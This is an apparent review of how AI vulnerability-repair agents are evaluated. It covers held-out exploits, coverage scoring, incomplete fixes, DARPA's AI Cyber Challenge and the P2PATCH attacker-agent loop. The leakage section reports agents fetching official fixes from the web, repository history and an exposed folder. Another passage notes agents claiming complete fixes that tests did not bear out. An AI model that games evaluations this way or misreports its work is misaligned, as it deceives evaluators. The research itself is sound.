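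A residual exploit needs other evidence that it targets the same bug, because an exploit for an unrelated bug would also work both before and after the fix. One approach is to compare how the program fails. *ContraFix* checks whether a variant produces the same failure signature as the original. Wang and colleagues used software to find similar sanitizer reports, then read those cases to see whether the crashes had the same cause.

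A crash's location doesn't reliably identify the bug, because different bugs may crash the program at the same line and one bug may crash it in several places. In the mruby flaw from PatchBench, a single compiler mistake made several routines in the virtual machine read the wrong memory. A strict comparison of crash locations would count the resulting crashes as separate vulnerabilities and discard the variants that a patch at the original crash site misses.

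Many flaws produce no crash report. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat two exploits as targeting the same vulnerability if they use the same reported weakness and violate the same security boundary, such as the rule that an archive must not write outside its directory. People applied this definition to the held-out exploits, but for the bypasses that P2PATCH's attacker agent found during repair, it was only an instruction in the prompt. The software confirmed that each bypass worked and rejected exact repeats of earlier commands, but it didn't check whether the bypass was truly distinct.

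### VulnRepairBench and its score

VulnRepairBench contains 101 vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, from 61 projects. Iranmanesh and colleagues started with 138 and dropped those they couldn't reproduce or certify exploits for. The C and C++ cases come from an extended version of VulnLoc and are mostly memory errors. The Java cases come from public advisories and include path traversal, cross-site scripting, and code or command injection.

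People wrote all the held-out exploits by hand before any scoring. Each of the 101 vulnerabilities has between one and 14 fix-closed exploits, 324 in total. Forty also have between one and five residual exploits, 66 in total.

For one vulnerability, the score is the share of conclusive runs in which the patch blocked the exploit:

coverage = blocked / (blocked + reproduced)

Macro coverage averages the scores for each vulnerability, so every vulnerability has equal weight. Micro coverage computes one score from all the exploits pooled together, so every exploit has equal weight. The table applies the formula to three real cases from the benchmark. In each case, the patch from P2PATCH and the patch from a simpler single-pass repair had the same coverage. The table's count of blocked exploits assumes that every run was conclusive.

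| Vulnerability | Fix-closed exploits | Blocked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-42889, commons-text | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| CVE-2022-4244, plexus-utils | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| CVE-2025-1584, solon | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Macro coverage is (0.33 + 1.00 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.78. Micro coverage is 8 / 16 = 0.50. The patches are the same, but micro coverage pools the exploits, so the commons-text case gets three-quarters of the weight because someone wrote more exploits for it.

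Iranmanesh and colleagues use macro coverage as their main measure for this reason. It has the opposite weakness, since the single exploit for solon counts as much as all 12 for commons-text, and a vulnerability with one exploit can only score 0 or 1. The size of an improvement can depend on the measure. On residual exploits, P2PATCH's gain over the single-pass repair is 0.20 by macro coverage and 0.30 by micro coverage. Pooling exploits can also count one oversight many times. Two vulnerabilities in Yamcs, a spacecraft control system, share an official fix and the gap it left, and together they supply 10 of the 66 residual exploits.

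Inconclusive runs earn no credit, but they can still raise the score because the formula leaves them out of the denominator. If four of the eight unblocked exploits for commons-text had timed out, coverage would have risen from 4/12 to 4/8, although the patch had blocked nothing more. Readers need the number of inconclusive runs beside the score, and Iranmanesh and colleagues report it separately. They also give a zero to any vulnerability for which a system produced no acceptable patch, so a system can't raise its average by skipping hard cases.

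### When the official fix is incomplete

All of this relies to some extent on the official fix, and official fixes are sometimes wrong. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch. One was CVE-2012-0038 in XFS, a file system in the Linux kernel. The first patch checked a count read from the disk, but the program could sometimes interpret the count as negative, which let it pass the check. The complete fix followed 18 days later. Corrections are often small, like the missing slash in plexus-utils. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) finds that in the Linux kernel, follow-up patches tend to be smaller than the incomplete patches they correct.

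If VulnRepairBench's residual exploits are valid, 40 official fixes left something open. To test this, Iranmanesh and colleagues went through each project's later history. They could determine the status of 23 gaps, which account for 37 of the 66 exploits. Developers had later closed 14 of the 23, typically about two years after the official fix, with the plexus-utils gap taking the longest. For 12 of the 14, the closing change or its linked issue names the same defect, so the developers closed these gaps deliberately. Iranmanesh and colleagues have so far run the exploits against the later code for eight of the 14 and confirmed that it blocks them.

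The other nine gaps were still open in August 2026, one and a half to ten years after the fixes that should have closed them. One is in a widely used tool that checks software for vulnerable components. The nine may not all be exploitable, because several of the exploits call a library function or a command-line tool directly, and an outside attacker may have no way to reach it. The remaining 29 exploits are weaker evidence because their gaps had an unclear status, never appeared in a released version, or lay outside what the original CVE covers.

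CyberGym found incomplete fixes by accident while its agents were trying to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The agents produced 759 PoVs that also crashed the patched versions, mostly for reasons unrelated to the patch. Wang and colleagues compared crash reports, read the similar cases, and confirmed 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects. One of the patches was still incomplete in the latest version. Another 35 of the PoVs crashed the latest version of their program and revealed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

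The CyberGym count, 18 out of 1,507, is about 1%, while the VulnRepairBench count, 40 out of 101, is about 40%. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often official fixes are incomplete. The CyberGym agents weren't looking for ways around the patches and failed to reproduce most of the vulnerabilities, so their count is a minimum. In VulnRepairBench, people searched each fix for gaps, and some of what they found may not matter in practice. The type of program explains only part of the difference, since 12 of the 41 C and C++ vulnerabilities in VulnRepairBench have residual exploits.

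Desai and colleagues report 32 PoVs that crash patched versions, from the 203 vulnerabilities on which they tested their system, PAGENT. They say each crash could come from an incomplete patch or from another bug, and they don't separate the two. Judging by their logs, many seem to be other bugs. PAGENT gives the agent feedback on how much of the program each input reached, and the agent responded with inputs that reached more code, some of it unrelated to the target. Someone still needs to investigate the 32 crashes before any can count as residual exploits.

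*X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, found 94 advisories for which the exploit still worked on the version listed as fixed. Some of those advisories may simply name the wrong version. When the researchers tried the exploits on the newest release of each package, only two packages were still vulnerable. Those two had more than 980,000 and 500,000 weekly downloads, and every advisory listed their latest versions as safe.

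A benchmark can correct its reference fixes once someone finds such a gap. In the 18 CyberGym cases, Wang and colleagues replaced the "fixed" version with the first one that fully closed the vulnerability. Iranmanesh and colleagues kept the original fixes and made the gaps part of the score. This makes their measurements harder to repeat, because an exploit for an open gap is also a working attack. They have reported the nine open gaps to the affected projects and are withholding 30 of the 66 residual exploits, along with 16 fix-closed exploits that share a harness with them, until the projects release a fix or agree that publication is safe.

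## How are the test exploits kept from the repairing model?

An exploit counts as held out only if the repair agent could not see it before finishing the patch. The official fix has to stay hidden too, because an agent that copies it gets full marks on every exploit the fix blocks without seeing any of them.

Le and colleagues measured how much an agent benefits from seeing the exploit used to score its patch. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older Anthropic model, 62 vulnerabilities in Go projects, once without the exploit and once with its source code in the prompt. The number of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59, while the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. On 25 C and C++ vulnerabilities, seeing the exploit changed neither count. Most of those exploits were input files that are hard to interpret by reading, and the bug description already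 included a crash trace.

Exploits and fixes can leak through several channels within a single evaluation:

| Channel | What can leak | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and advisory text | A working exploit, or an identifier that leads to the fix | Remove identifiers, links and exploit text |
| Files in the container | The official fix, the developer's test or the hidden exploits | Copy in only what the agent may read, and add the scoring files after it finishes |
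| Repository history | The commit with the fix, or an earlier fix for a related bug | Delete the history and start a new one with a single commit |
| Web access | The public fix, advisory or exploit | Cut the whole container off from the internet |
| Training data | A fix or exploit that the model remembers | Use vulnerabilities that are newer than the model or newly planted |

### Leaks through the web, the history and the files

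Le and colleagues documented three of these leaks in runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the agent was asked to repair xz, a Go library for compressed files, where a crafted input could make the function `ReadUvarint` read without limit. It had web access, as Claude Code does by default. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests about that function, and the fourth fetched the official fix. Eleven turns later it finished a patch, citing the fix's URL. The patch stopped the exploit and passed the developer's test.

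Search engines index public bug reports within hours, and a function name or issue number is usually enough to find the fix. Even without a search tool, an agent with a command line can download pages with `curl` or get the project's newest commits with `git fetch`. The researchers' default harness therefore puts the container on a private network, where it can reach only the server that passes its requests to the model.

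The second leak came from the repository history of Bluemonday, a Go library that strips dangerous code out of HTML. The researchers deliberately left the full history in place for this run. According to the bug description, the flaw was a recurrence of issue #56. The agent searched the history for that number, found the earlier fix, and followed it almost line for line. This patch also passed both tests.

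The commit the agent found was older than the vulnerable version, so deleting only later commits wouldn't have prevented the leak. Le and colleagues normally delete the whole history, which makes the task less realistic because a developer looking into a recurring bug would also search the history. A benchmark could keep the older commits to stay realistic, but someone would then have to check them for fixes that give the answer away.

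The third leak was a permissions fault. An early version of the harness ran the agent as root, the administrator account, which can read any file, and told it to look up what it needed in a folder that also held the official fix and the developer's test. The task was to repair a crash in PHP's debugger. The agent's first six actions all involved this folder, where a configuration file gave the location of the fix, and its final edits were identical to the official ones. The file also listed the fix's commit identifier and the address of the bug report, which would have been enough to find the fix online. The researchers now run the agent under an ordinary user account and copy the files it may read into a separate folder.

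In all three leaks, the agent used tools and files that the harness had given it. The permissions fault affected about 5% of cases in a full run over the researchers' 112 vulnerabilities, and the other two leaks affected at least as many. That is enough to change a ranking when competing systems are a few percentage points apart.

Many benchmarks leave these channels open. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed blocks network access at the container level, and six of them, including SEC-bench and ARVO, keep the full repository history. PatchAgent's benchmark deletes the history from the copy of the code that it patches, but not from the copy that the agent reads.

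A study can also look for leaks afterwards and discard the affected attempts. 1Password discarded 400 attempts this way, about 6% of its total. This approach could miss an attempt that reached the fix indirectly. The exclusions make little difference to the result, since counting all 400 as clean fixes would have raised the clean-fix rate only from 26% to about 31%. 1Password released the flagged patches with the rest, so others can check what it removed.

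### How P2PATCH separates repair from scoring

Iranmanesh and colleagues combine most of these controls in one procedure, which other evaluations could copy.

1. People write the held-out exploits by hand and finalise them before any scoring.
2. The agent receives a redacted description of the flaw. It gives the type of weakness, the relevant places in the code and, where available, the route by which outside data reaches the dangerous operation. It omits the CVE identifier, the official fix and any exploit text from the advisory.
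3. The harness starts the agent in a new working copy of the code, with web retrieval turned off and no settings carried over from other sessions.
4. The agent writes its patch. If the method calls for a PoV during repair, an agent has to build one, and that PoV doesn't count towards the final score.
5. Two reviewers check the finished patch for damage such as deleted tests or removed security checks. They don't know which model or method produced it, and they can't see the held-out exploits.
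6. The harness then adds the held-out exploits to the container and runs them against the patch. The agent gets no further turn.

The timing in the last step protects the exploits most. Their files aren't in the container during repair, so a permissions fault there can't expose them.

Redaction is weaker because the agent still sees all the source code, and a model that knows plexus-utils will recognise it from the `Expand` class without the CVE number. The agent may also be able to read the repository's history, because the working copy is a Git worktree, which normally shares its history with the repository it came from. It could then repeat the bluemonday search unless someone has removed the relevant commits or the harness blocks commands that read them.

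Iranmanesh and colleagues claim only that the agents can't read or run the scoring exploits during repair. They accept that a model may already know a vulnerability from its training.

### Estimating how often models recall a fix

The public code used to train models probably includes many official fixes, and no container setting can remove what a model learned from them. Shen and colleagues estimated how often this training shows in models' patches by comparing their patches for the 300 SEC-bench tasks with the developers' fixes.

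A plain text comparison misses many near-copies. For a flaw in the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed a loop elsewhere. The researchers therefore designed a similarity score called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3*B* + 0.3*B*ᵥᵥ + 0.2*M*ₐ + 0.2*M*ᵈ

*B* measures how many short sequences of code in the model's patch also appear in the developers' patch. It treats added and removed lines as different, ignores comments, and replaces text and numbers with placeholders. *B*ᵥᵥ does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `while`. *M*ₐ compares the branches and loops in the code around the edit, and *M*ᵈ compares how values pass between variables in that code.

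The researchers counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. To choose that threshold, they had another model, Kimi K2.6, repair 100 vulnerabilities from ARVO, and three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the official one. In a test on another 100 vulnerabilities, the three judged every patch above the threshold to be similar, along with 1.1% of those below it.

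| Model | Memorised, model alone | Memorised, model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

The models working alone saw only the code that the official fix had changed, plus some definitions it relied on, and couldn't run anything. The agents had the whole project, the crash report and the exploit. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix.

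The three security researchers judged whether patches were similar, and patches can be similar without the model having remembered anything. Many memory errors have an obvious repair, such as the five-byte check in GraphicsMagick, and two programmers working separately could write almost the same line. An agent that can test its patches will probably reach the obvious repair more often than a model that can't. Some agents may also have found the fix during the run, since SEC-bench keeps the full repository history and its containers allow outgoing connections by default.

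The estimate could also be too low, because a model may have memorized what caused a bug and written a different fix. The 25% is therefore best read as the share of patches that might be copies. Shen and colleagues are similarly cautious, since the companies don't publish their training data.

Le and colleagues argue that exact recall can't explain most of their findings, because a model that recited the official fix would also pass the developer's test, and many patches that stopped the exploit failed that test. This rules out exact recall only for the patches that failed.

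### Vulnerabilities that the model hasn't seen

The most direct remedy is to use vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data was collected. 1Password chose its six vulnerabilities for this reason. Few such vulnerabilities are available, and each stops being new once later models train on it. A model with web access can also look up the fix, which is usually public by the time a benchmark can use the vulnerability. The 400 flagged attempts all involved recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

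A newly planted vulnerability has no published fix. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had experts write 63 by hand, which Shen and colleagues consider too expensive to do on a large scale. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also planted the flaws in their benchmark. The agent's container still has to be offline, because an agent that can download the project's public version can compare it with the altered code and see what changed.

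On PatchBench, where old vulnerabilities sit in newer, rewritten code, the share of patches counted as memorised by the same DiffBLEU cutoff fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of that drop is unrelated to memory, because PatchBench's tasks are harder and about 40% of the patches scored zero for editing completely different places from the reference patch. Rewriting the code stops a model from copying a fix, but the model can still use what it knows about the bug. For example, a model that remembers that mruby's compiler used the wrong threshold could look for that threshold in the rewritten code.

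Residual exploits offer some protection against memorization, because a model that reproduces the official fix from memory will fail on all of them. The protection is weaker when the developers later blocked those exploits with a second fix, as they did in plexus-utils, because the model may have learned that fix too.

### Comparing two methods on one model

Memorised fixes distort a single score more than they distort a comparison between two repair methods that use the same model. Suppose a model has memorised the fixes for 20 of 100 vulnerabilities and repairs those 20 with either method. Of the other 80, it repairs 40 with method A and 48 with method B. Its success rates on these unfamiliar vulnerabilities are 50% and 60%, whereas its benchmark scores are 60% and 68%. Both scores are too high, but the gap between them shrinks only from 10 points to 8, and method B still scores higher.

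Iranmanesh and colleagues make this argument for their own comparisons, in which each method runs the same model in the same coding agent. It holds only if memorization helps both methods about equally. The DiffBLEU results cast some doubt on this, since the same models produced about twice as many near-copies in an agent as alone. Using the same coding agent for both methods reduces this risk, but a method that gives the model more turns may give it more chances to recall memorized material. Comparisons between different models lack this protection, because each model was trained on different data.

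### Checking exploits that nobody can see

Because the exploits are hidden, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, such as an exploit that looks for a stray file in the wrong directory. Iranmanesh and colleagues point out that they score every method with the same exploits, so a faulty one doesn't favour either side of a comparison. A faulty exploit can still distort the absolute scores. The same team also built P2PATCH and assembled its exploits, which makes an outside check more valuable.

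A benchmark can release its exploits after scoring. Iranmanesh and colleagues have published 344 of their 390 held-out exploits, together with the containers and scoring scripts, so anyone can repeat the certification runs. But published exploits no longer work as hidden tests for models that can look them up or train on them, so the next evaluation needs new ones. A benchmark can also publish a cryptographic hash of each hidden file before scoring, which lets readers confirm later that nobody changed it.

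The other option is an audit, in which independent reviewers get the exploits in confidence, certify them again by the same rules, and publish their findings but not the exploits. The suite then stays usable, but everyone else has to trust the auditors. The P2PATCH team allows something similar for the 46 exploits it is withholding for safety reasons. Researchers and the projects' maintainers can ask for access, and the scores for every vulnerability are already public.

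## How did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge test patches with rival teams' exploits?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, got many of its test exploits from the contestants, whereas the exploits in VulnRepairBench came from people who wrote them for that purpose. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds vulnerabilities and writes patches without human help. In the final, seven of these systems worked on the same software. When one submitted a PoV to prove that it had found a vulnerability, that PoV also became a test of every other team's patch for that vulnerability.

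The 2024 semifinal used a weaker test than the final. Teams had to submit their own PoV with each patch, and the organisers checked the patch against that PoV alone, which left the test open to oracle reuse. Under the final's rules, set out in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team could submit a patch without an exploit. To earn points, the patch had to stop every PoV that the organisers had collected for the vulnerability, from any team or from themselves. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the contest by organisers, competitors and others, gives another reason for the change. The old rule held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding vulnerabilities, because they had no PoV to submit.

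### The software and the exploits

The final had 48 scored challenges, built from 24 open-source projects such as curl, Wireshark and the Java library PDFBox. Some challenges required the system to search a whole project, and others only the effects of a recent change. The organisers knew of 63 vulnerabilities in the code. They had written most by hand, modelling them on old bugs, so that a language model could not recall the fix. They also restricted internet access and banned teams from comparing the code with the project's public version.

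Every challenge had one or more harnesses, small programs that pass a block of input to some part of the project. A PoV consisted of an input and the name of the harness to run it with, and it had to cause a crash. This made PoVs from different teams easy to pool and rerun, but it limited how much they could differ. The video decoder dav1d had only one harness, so every PoV for it entered the same way, while the traffic-analysis library nDPI had 55.

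### From submission to score

1. While a challenge was open, for six or twelve hours, each system submitted PoVs. The organisers' software reran them and rejected any that did not crash the program reliably.
2. Systems also submitted patches. The software applied each patch on its own to the original code, built the program, and ran functional tests, some of which the organisers might have written and kept to themselves. A system could ask whether its patch had passed these checks.
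3. After the deadline, the organisers pooled the PoVs from all teams with their own and grouped them by vulnerability.
4. They ran the patches against the groups. A patch earned credit for a vulnerability only if it stopped every PoV in the group.
5. If a team had submitted several patches that worked, the organisers chose which to score. They preferred narrowly targeted patches, then the smallest set that fixed the most vulnerabilities, then later submissions over earlier ones.
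6. People reviewed the patches.

This timing kept rival teams' exploits hidden. No system received them, and the organisers ran them only after teams could no longer submit patches. PoVs from rivals and the organisers were therefore held-out exploits for the team that wrote a patch, although the tests also included any PoVs from that team.

### DARPA's worked example

The guide illustrates the grouping with seven PoVs from teams A to D and three from the challenge authors (CA). The table shows the resulting groups, and its last column counts the exploits that one of the teams would not have seen before its patch was tested against them.

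| Vulnerability | PoVs in the group | Unseen exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Vuln-1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1, CA-1 | 3 for team B |
| Vuln-2 | A-2, CA-2 | 1 for team A |
| Vuln-3 | D-2, CA-3 | 1 for team D |
| Vuln-4 | C-1 | 0 for team C |

Vuln-1 has five variants from four sources. Suppose team A's patch stops A-1, B-1, B-2 and CA-1, but D-1 still crashes the program. The patch would have a coverage of 0.8 under VulnRepairBench but would earn nothing for Vuln-1 in the final.

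Team C's patch for Vuln-4 is tested only against C-1, the exploit that team C found itself. The semifinal used exploits in the same way, and a patch that blocks C-1 and nothing else would pass this test. Pooling provides the weakest test for patches to the vulnerabilities that the fewest teams find, and these may well be the patches that most need checking.

The organisers presumably had a PoV for every vulnerability they planted, so Vuln-4 probably represents one they did not know about. Such vulnerabilities were common. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the real code and patched 12. For any that only one team found, the pool probably held only that team's exploits. Patches for planted vulnerabilities would at least have faced an exploit from the organisers. This includes the patch for the one in dav1d, which only Trail of Bits, the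 second-placed team, dealt with successfully.

### Grouping the exploits

Because a patch had to stop every exploit in a group, one misplaced exploit could change the result. If the organisers put an exploit for a neighbouring bug into the group for Vuln-1, a complete patch for Vuln-1 would fail. If they split the exploits for Vuln-1 into two groups, a narrow patch could earn credit by stopping only the exploits in one of them.

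The organisers combined several methods, including comparing the crashes and what DARPA calls "designed-patch deduplication". This probably means running each PoV against the organisers' own fix for a planted vulnerability and grouping the PoVs that the fix stops. If so, it could, like CyberGym's rule, misplace exploits that get past an incomplete fix, unless another method grouped them correctly.

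Comparing crashes is also difficult. The organisers planted five memory errors in one large function of the network tool shadowsocks-libev, and the resulting crashes differ only in line number. Some teams' tools treated the five errors as one vulnerability, so the teams missed the chance to report them separately.

Three systems patched some of these five errors without a PoV for them. They recognised that the same mistake occurred in several places and fixed the other instances too. These patches stopped exploits that the systems had never had. Crediting such patches is an advantage of the new rule, because the semifinal's rules would have given them no credit.

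### Points for a patch

A patch that passed was worth six points multiplied by a time factor τ:

patch value = 6 × τ, where τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × length of the window)

A patch earned close to six points if submitted at the start of the window, 4.5 halfway through and three at the deadline. A proof of vulnerability (PoV) earned at most two.

The time factor slightly rewarded a team for submitting early, perhaps before it had tested its patch thoroughly. In a six-hour window, five more minutes of testing lowered the score by 0.04 points and a full hour lowered it by half a point, whereas a patch that failed on one hidden variant lost its whole value.

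The organisers then multiplied the team's total for the challenge, including its points for PoVs, by an accuracy multiplier:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. A patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to apply or build, if it fixed no vulnerability, or if the organisers did not choose it for scoring. The multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 at *r* = 0.5 and 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.684 at *r* = 0.25.

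DARPA intended the multiplier to discourage teams from brute-forcing the scorer or using it as an oracle, for example by submitting many patches in the hope that one would pass. The table shows how strong the deterrent was for a team that submits a two-point PoV for one vulnerability and then one or more patches. It leaves out the time factor and the bonus for linking a patch to its PoV.

| Patches submitted | *r* | Multiplier | Score |
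|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| One correct | 2/2 | 1 | 8.0 |
| One correct, two wrong | 2/4 | 0.9375 | 7.5 |
| One correct, six wrong | 2/8 | 0.684 | 5.5 |

Two incorrect patches lowered a team's score by only half a point, so a team unsure of its patch had good reason to submit a second or third version. Even six incorrect patches left a team better off than submitting none, provided that one more worked. The penalty was larger for a team with more points at stake, because it also reduced the points for every other vulnerability in the challenge. The timing probably protected the hidden exploits more than the multiplier did, since a team couldn't find out which of its patches had stopped them and use that to write a better one.

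A system could use the functional tests, but not the exploits, to check its patches. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not count as inaccurate, and the system could learn of the failure and try again. DARPA allowed this because developers also revise patches after automatic tests fail.

The multiplier changed the final ranking. Theori would have scored 227.0 points without it, ahead of Trail of Bits at 220.0. The penalties reduced Theori's score to 210.7 and Trail of Bits' to 219.4, so Trail of Bits won the second prize of $3 million and Theori won the third prize of $1.5 million.

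### The results

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number planted as 70 and later corrected it to 63. The teams therefore patched 68% of all the planted vulnerabilities and 80% of those they found, although the announcement gives 68% as the share of those they found.

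In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%. They patched a higher share in the final, under a stricter test, but the software, budgets and language models had also changed, so comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter test.

The figure of 43 counts every vulnerability that at least one team patched. The next table gives the results by team, using figures from Zhang and colleagues. For each system, the second column shows how many of its own PoVs it tried on a patch before submitting the patch.

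| Team | PoVs tried before submission | Patches counted for accuracy | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | All | 37 | 31 (84%) |
| Trail of Bits | Up to 15 per sanitizer | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Theori | All | 63 | 20 (32%) |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | Up to 5 | 60 | 14 (23%) |
| Shellphish | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | All | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

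Overall, 99 of the 202 patches were accurate. The other 103 included redundant patches and patches that did not build, so not all of them were shallow repairs. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103, and Zhang and colleagues trace most of the two teams' failures to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tended to test patches on several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had no inaccurate patches, but only 11 of its submissions counted, and Zhang and colleagues think the particular vulnerabilities it patched also helped. Theori also tested on all its PoVs and still had a low accuracy rate, so the table doesn't show how much this testing helped.

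### Why the organisers rejected patches

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many patches stopped the team's own exploit and failed only on another team's, which would be the most useful figure for judging the method. They also don't report how many patches passed every pooled exploit before a reviewer found them wrong. The contest's records should contain this information, since the organisers have every patch and every PoV. Zhang and colleagues plan to release the data when DARPA's timetable allows.

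The winning team's results suggest that these rejections were fairly common. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, reports plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities. The organisers awarded points for 31 of them after inspecting the patches by hand. The other 11 may have failed on a rival's exploit, changed what the program does, or missed the cause in a way that only someone reading the patch would notice.

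Human review mattered because some bad patches stop every exploit. In one of DARPA's examples, a program frees the same memory twice. Deleting every call to `free` stops all variants of the attack, but the program then never releases any memory. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, the manual check meant that systems had to produce correct patches, not just ones that passed the PoV and the tests.

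Zhang and colleagues also tried two simpler repair agents, one of them a component of Team Atlanta's system, on the 63 vulnerabilities outside the contest. The agents produced 110 patches that passed all the automatic checks, but the researchers read the patches and judged 46 of them (42%) to be wrong.

More exploits could expose some of these mistakes. In libexif, a library that reads photo metadata, an agent cleared an invalid pointer in the code that called a faulty memory function but did not repair the function itself, so an exploit that reaches the function from elsewhere might still work. No exploit can expose other mistakes, such as one in a patch for the archive library commons-compress. The patch stopped a path traversal attack by rewriting relative links as absolute ones, when it should have checked the links and left them unchanged.

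### How varied were the pooled exploits?

The seven teams searched for vulnerabilities in different ways, some mainly with fuzzers and others with language models that read the code and wrote inputs for it. Their PoVs were therefore likely to be more varied than PoVs from a single tool, and the organisers got them with little extra work.

However, the rules gave teams little reason to submit several variants. A second PoV for the same vulnerability earned no extra points, and it replaced the first for scoring but was worth less because it came later. All seven teams filtered out PoVs that seemed to repeat an earlier one, so they may have discarded some of the variants that would have tested patches best. A team could have gained by submitting an unusual variant that made its rivals' patches fail, but Zhang and colleagues describe no team doing so.

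The number of PoVs is also a poor measure of their variety. The teams submitted 2,519, but nearly half came from Lacrosse, whose system broke down early and then produced more than 1,200 exploits for a single vulnerability.

### Exploits aimed at the original program

Teams wrote their exploits for the original program without seeing their rivals' patches, and the organisers later ran those exploits on patched versions. An exploit could defeat a rival's patch only if it happened to differ from that team's own exploits in a way the patch did not handle.

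With plexus-utils, a team attacking the original code would have earned full credit for an archive with the entry `../escape.txt`. The team would have had no reason to look for `../target_EVIL/f`, which is useful only against code that has the 2016 prefix check. If no team or organiser had thought of that second entry, a patch with the same flaw as the 2016 check would have passed.

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, was closer to a direct contest over patches. Its systems worked without source code, on compiled programs for a special operating system called DECREE. In the 2016 final, a team could replace its programs with patched versions, and its rivals' exploits then ran against the replacements. An exploit that worked on the original could fail on the patched version, so the attacker had a reason to find another.

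How far an attacker could adapt depends on what it could see. With a copy of the patched program, it could look for a gap in the patch. If it saw only whether its exploit had worked, it would have had to guess what had changed. Zhang and colleagues compare the two contests' targets and their use of AI, but don't describe what each team could see of its rivals' programs. They suggest future contests in which systems attack competitors' patches.

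## How does an attacker agent test a patch, and does the contest improve repairs?

An attacker agent works on the patched program, usually with a record of what the patch changed, so it can look for flaws specific to that patch. The teams in DARPA's contest, by contrast, attacked the original program and never saw their rivals' patches. P2PATCH, a repair system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, uses an attacker agent on its own patches. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already stopped the known exploit. When the repair agent then had to fix each bypass, the finished patches blocked more held-out exploits than single-pass patches did, although the result did not change for most vulnerabilities.

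### The P2PATCH procedure

P2PATCH uses one model as both the repair agent, which edits the program, and the attacker agent, which writes exploits. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, calls each agent in turn and runs its output. In the experiments, each run began with a redacted description of the flaw.

1. **Make the finding executable.** The attacker agent writes an exploit *e*₀ for the original program. If it has no working exploit after three attempts, the run ends in failure.
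2. **Patch.** The repair agent reads the description, the code and *e*₀, and writes a patch. If *e*₀ still works, the agent sees the output and can correct the patch up to twice.
3. **Attack.** The attacker agent receives the patched program and looks for a different exploit for the same vulnerability.
4. **Extend the list.** If the new exploit works, the orchestrator adds it to a list *E*, which already holds *e*₀. Nothing ever leaves the list.
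5. **Patch again.** The next patch must stop both the new exploit and *e*₀, again with up to two corrections.
6. **Repeat steps 3 to 5** for at most four rounds. The loop ends early if the attacker agent proposes nothing, or proposes an exploit that doesn't work.
7. **Replay the list.** The orchestrator runs every bypass against the last patch and rejects the patch if any of them works.
8. **Run the regression tests.** The repair agent may correct the patch if a test fails, as long as *e*₀ stays blocked.

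Suppose the repair agent had written the 2016 prefix check for plexus-utils. That check would block the known exploit, `../escape.txt`. The attacker agent could read the new condition, find that `startsWith` ignores where a directory name ends, and try `../target_EVIL/f`. After the orchestrator confirmed that the file landed outside the target, the repair agent would have to block both entries, which it could do by adding the missing slash to the end of the prefix.

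P2PATCH stops if it can't demonstrate the flaw in step 1, so it can miss a repair that a simpler system would have produced. The rule exists because an exploit that never worked would also fail after the patch, and the patch would get credit for stopping it.

The list grows, but P2PATCH doesn't check all of it in every round. A patch written in round three could reopen the bypass from round one, and P2PATCH wouldn't detect this until step 7, which allows no corrections. No run in the main experiment failed at that step. In step 8, the published pseudocode requires a correction made for the regression tests to pass *e*₀ again but not the later bypasses, so the correction could reopen one of them unnoticed.

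### Why execution decides

In each of these steps, the orchestrator runs the exploit and determines the outcome from the result, not from either agent's opinion. An inconclusive run counts in favor of neither agent.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are poor judges of their own repairs. The study audited a sample of runs, including repairs of vulnerabilities that had no public fix. Among those repairs with known scores, the agent claimed a complete fix in 12, and nine of the 12 earned less than full marks from the tests. An attacker agent can also wrongly report that it has bypassed a patch, which would send the repair agent after a flaw that doesn't exist.

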